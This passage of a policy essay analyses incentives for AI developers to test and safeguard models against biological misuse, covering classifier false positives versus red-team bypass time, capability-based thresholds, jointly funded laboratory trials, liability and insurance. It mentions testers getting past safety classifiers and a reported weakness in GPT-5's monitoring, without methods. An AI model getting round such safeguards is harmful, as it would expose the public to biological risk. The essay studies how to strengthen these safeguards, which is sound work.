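The first two recommendations matter most for competition. Suppose two companies run their classifiers on the same 10,000 harmless biology prompts. The first company's classifier blocks 200 and the second's blocks 50. Customers will prefer the second, which may be better designed. But if skilled testers need 40 hours to get past the first classifier and only three to get past the second, the second company probably reduced its false positives by weakening its protection. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from the false positives alone. Anthropic's published figure for Fable 5's improved classifier has the same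 limitation, since it covers only fallbacks.

It also helps to measure how well the model performs after someone gets past its safeguards. A weakness that leaves an attacker with poor answers, like the possible one FAR.AI found in GPT-5's monitoring, is less serious than one that gives him the model's full capabilities, but both would count equally in a simple tally of successful attacks.

Even if both measures are published, a biologist who is tired of refusals may still choose the weaker classifier, since she bears almost none of the risk. Officials, insurers and large institutional buyers would therefore have to act on the robustness figures. GovAI sketches combined "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a product's protection is adequate against different kinds of attacker. If a regulator required a minimum level, no developer could win customers by going below it. Shared measures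 would also let outsiders check OpenAI's clause about rivals, since they currently have no agreed way to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards are stronger than a rival's.

The fourth recommendation could weaken the incentive to understate capability near a threshold. If safeguards cost nothing below the threshold and 10 units above it, a developer with a borderline model saves 10 units by tilting one judgement call toward lower capability. If the cost instead rises with capability in five steps of 2 units, doing so saves only 2. Hiding a large increase in capability would still save as much as before.

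Developers could learn to do well on a shared benchmark without improving their safeguards, for example by training a classifier on similar prompts. An independent body could limit this by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly. GovAI's report also notes that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model itself and leave out some other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release, which trusted access depends on.

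### Safeguards unless tests rule out danger

A safeguard standard does little to constrain a developer that never concludes its model needs safeguards. It would do more if it required developers to treat any model above a set level of general ability as dangerous in biology unless good tests showed otherwise. A developer would then bear the cost of safeguards even if it skipped the tests, so it would no longer gain by skipping them, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

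Anthropic and OpenAI did a version of this when they restricted Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as a precaution. But each company decided for itself, model by model, whether it was uncertain enough to act. The EU and Illinois use a fixed trigger, the amount of computing used in training, to determine which developers have extra duties to assess risk or write a framework. Those duties do not include putting biology safeguards on a particular model.

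The simplest threshold would be an amount of computing power. The developer knows this amount before running any biology test, and officials can check it against hardware records. But it is a crude measure, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. At the EU's threshold, the rule might eventually cover hundreds of models.

General benchmarks in science, reasoning and long practical tasks would follow ability more closely. Unlike biology tests, they also give developers a reason to score well. Customers compare these scores, so a company that held its model back to avoid safeguards would make its product look worse. A regulator could base the threshold on an earlier model's scores. For instance, any new model that matched Claude Opus 4 on an agreed group of tests would start with safeguards, because Anthropic could not rule out danger from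 Claude Opus 4. The tests would have to be hard enough to separate current models, and the regulator would need to replace them as scores approached the maximum.

Some dangerous models could fall below such a level. A small model trained mainly on biological data might be poor at general tasks but very good at designing proteins, so it would need a separate trigger. The rule would also apply to some harmless models. For example, a model might have strong general skills but know little about viruses because its developer removed hazardous biology from the training data. The developer should be able to drop the safeguards if it can show this, which would reward it for making the model less dangerous.

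A developer could abuse the rule's exemption by running a weak test, finding nothing and claiming that it had ruled out danger. An outside body would therefore have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, including how much elicitation the testers attempted and how small an effect the study could detect. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices would fail because it could not detect a small enough effect. A study that could pass would be large and expensive, and many developers would keep the safeguards instead of paying for it.

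### Laboratory studies that developers pay for together

Developers can share the cost of a laboratory trial so that each pays less. In the earlier example, safeguards cost 10, and a developer could avoid them only by running a trial that cost 6. The trial was worth paying for only if the model had more than a 60% chance of proving safe. If four developers split the cost, each pays 1.5, and the chance needed falls to 15%.

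Developers have already tried this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, were funding a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices do expert-level biology. This is probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research group Active Site ran with some funding from the Forum. The trial closely fits the description, except that the announcement mentions a single AI model and participants in the trial used several.

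The trial also shows why pooling is necessary. It had about 77 people in each group. By a standard calculation, a trial with the same low success rate would need about 320 to 400 people in each group, depending on how strict the statistical test is, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Few companies would pay for a trial of that size on their own, particularly if they would probably have to inconvenience their customers as a result.

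A joint study can also reduce the business each company loses by adding safeguards. If it covers several companies' models and finds danger, the companies all have to respond at about the same time, so blocked customers have fewer places to go. No company can quietly drop the study or leave it out of a report, because the others know about it.

But all the funders may prefer a reassuring answer, so it matters who controls the design and publication. The funders of Hong and colleagues' trial had no authority over its design, but it is less clear whether they could have delayed or stopped publication. The paper's publication is only weak evidence of independence, because AI companies could welcome its main result, and an alarming result would have tested that independence more.

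Some delay may be legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum also supported new biothreat benchmarks, and it said that one could not be released until it had been reviewed for hazardous material. Such a review is sensible, but whoever conducts it can also hold up an embarrassing paper. A better contract would let the researchers publish their main result by a fixed date, whatever they found, and let an independent biosecurity body remove dangerous details. The funders could comment on a draft but not veto it.

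Industry funding sometimes supports research whose results are unwelcome to the industry. Through its work with the AI Safety Fund, the Forum supported the Virology Capabilities Test, on which leading models now far outscore human experts. This result is one of the main reasons to think the models are dangerous.

Speed is a harder problem to solve. The trial's results came out in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results give "some confidence" that there was no large effect, but it calls for rigorous laboratory measurement to continue. A permanent programme could repeat the same tasks every year with new participants and the latest models. Its results would still come too late for most launches, but they would show whether the gap between the models' good answers on screen and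 participants' success in the laboratory was closing. Developers could use that to judge how far to trust their cheaper tests.

### Liability, insurance and protection for honest developers

Liability raises the developer's own loss from a disaster, so it rewards a developer that tests and then prevents the harm. It can have the opposite effect if the test results become evidence in court. To see when, suppose that a developer needs safeguards only if a test finds danger, and that its model has a 0.4 chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs it 20 in damages on average, and safeguards stop 80% of incidents. A developer that skips the test earns 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 92. One that tests accurately adds safeguards to a dangerous model, pays for the incidents they fail to stop, and earns

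0.4 × (90 − 0.2 × 20 × k) + 0.6 × 100 − 2 = 94 − 1.6k.

The factor k is how much damages grow because the developer's records prove that it knew of the danger. If the records make no difference, k is 1 and the developer earns 92.4, so testing is slightly better for it. If k exceeds 1.25, not testing is better. A developer could be worse off for testing even if it responded to the result exactly as the public would want.

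Courts could restore the incentive to test by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. If this raised the damages for an untested model from 20 to 30, a developer that skipped the test would earn only 88, and testing would be better unless k exceeded 3.75. Strict liability would also help because victims would not have to prove what the developer knew, though the developer's records could still expose it to extra punishment.

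Developers can pass some of their liability on to customers. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted access, a customer must cover what OpenAI owes to others if someone using the approved credentials breaks the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. The clause gives universities a reason to supervise their laboratories, which they can do better than OpenAI can. It also reduces OpenAI's loss from approving the wrong customer. Neither effect would be large in a pandemic, since few universities could pay for the damage.

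Insurance replaces a rare, distant loss with a yearly premium, and an insurer can charge less for a model that has passed a rigorous test. But the discount may be smaller than the cost of testing. Suppose one in 1,000 dangerous releases leads to an incident and the policy covers up to 5,000. The expected payout for a dangerous release is then 5, so a fair premium for an untested model with a 0.4 chance of being dangerous is 2. Testing, with safeguards when needed, costs 6 on average but would reduce the premium by at most 2. The policy would have to cover 15,000 before the saving could match the cost. Insurers are unlikely to offer that much for a risk with almost no claims history, so a government that wanted insurance to encourage testing would probably have to require coverage by law and share the largest losses.

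An insurer can also discourage testing by accident. If it asks applicants only whether they know of any serious danger, a developer that has tested may have to say yes and pay more, while one that has not can truthfully say no. Requiring every applicant to pass the same outside test would remove the advantage of not testing.

Lawmakers could protect developers that test and disclose in good faith. Full immunity would go too far, because if any test were enough to earn it, a developer could pay 2 for a test that never finds danger, sell the model without safeguards and keep 98, more than it would earn by testing accurately. California's SB 813 is more cautious, since it lets a proper audit count in court without deciding the case.

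A narrower protection would bring k back towards 1. The developer would still compensate victims, but nobody could use the developer's own test results to increase its punishment if it had met an outside standard, reported the results to the government before release and promptly added the safeguards the results showed were needed. A developer that found a danger and sold the model without safeguards would get no protection. Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has similarly reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, though it can still recover the money they saved by breaking the rules.

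Such a rule would be useful only if fear of lawsuits discourages biology tests, and there is little public evidence either way. No court has yet decided how much a developer owes for a pandemic that its model helped to start, so lawyers can only guess at k, and a cautious one might advise the company not to commission the study.
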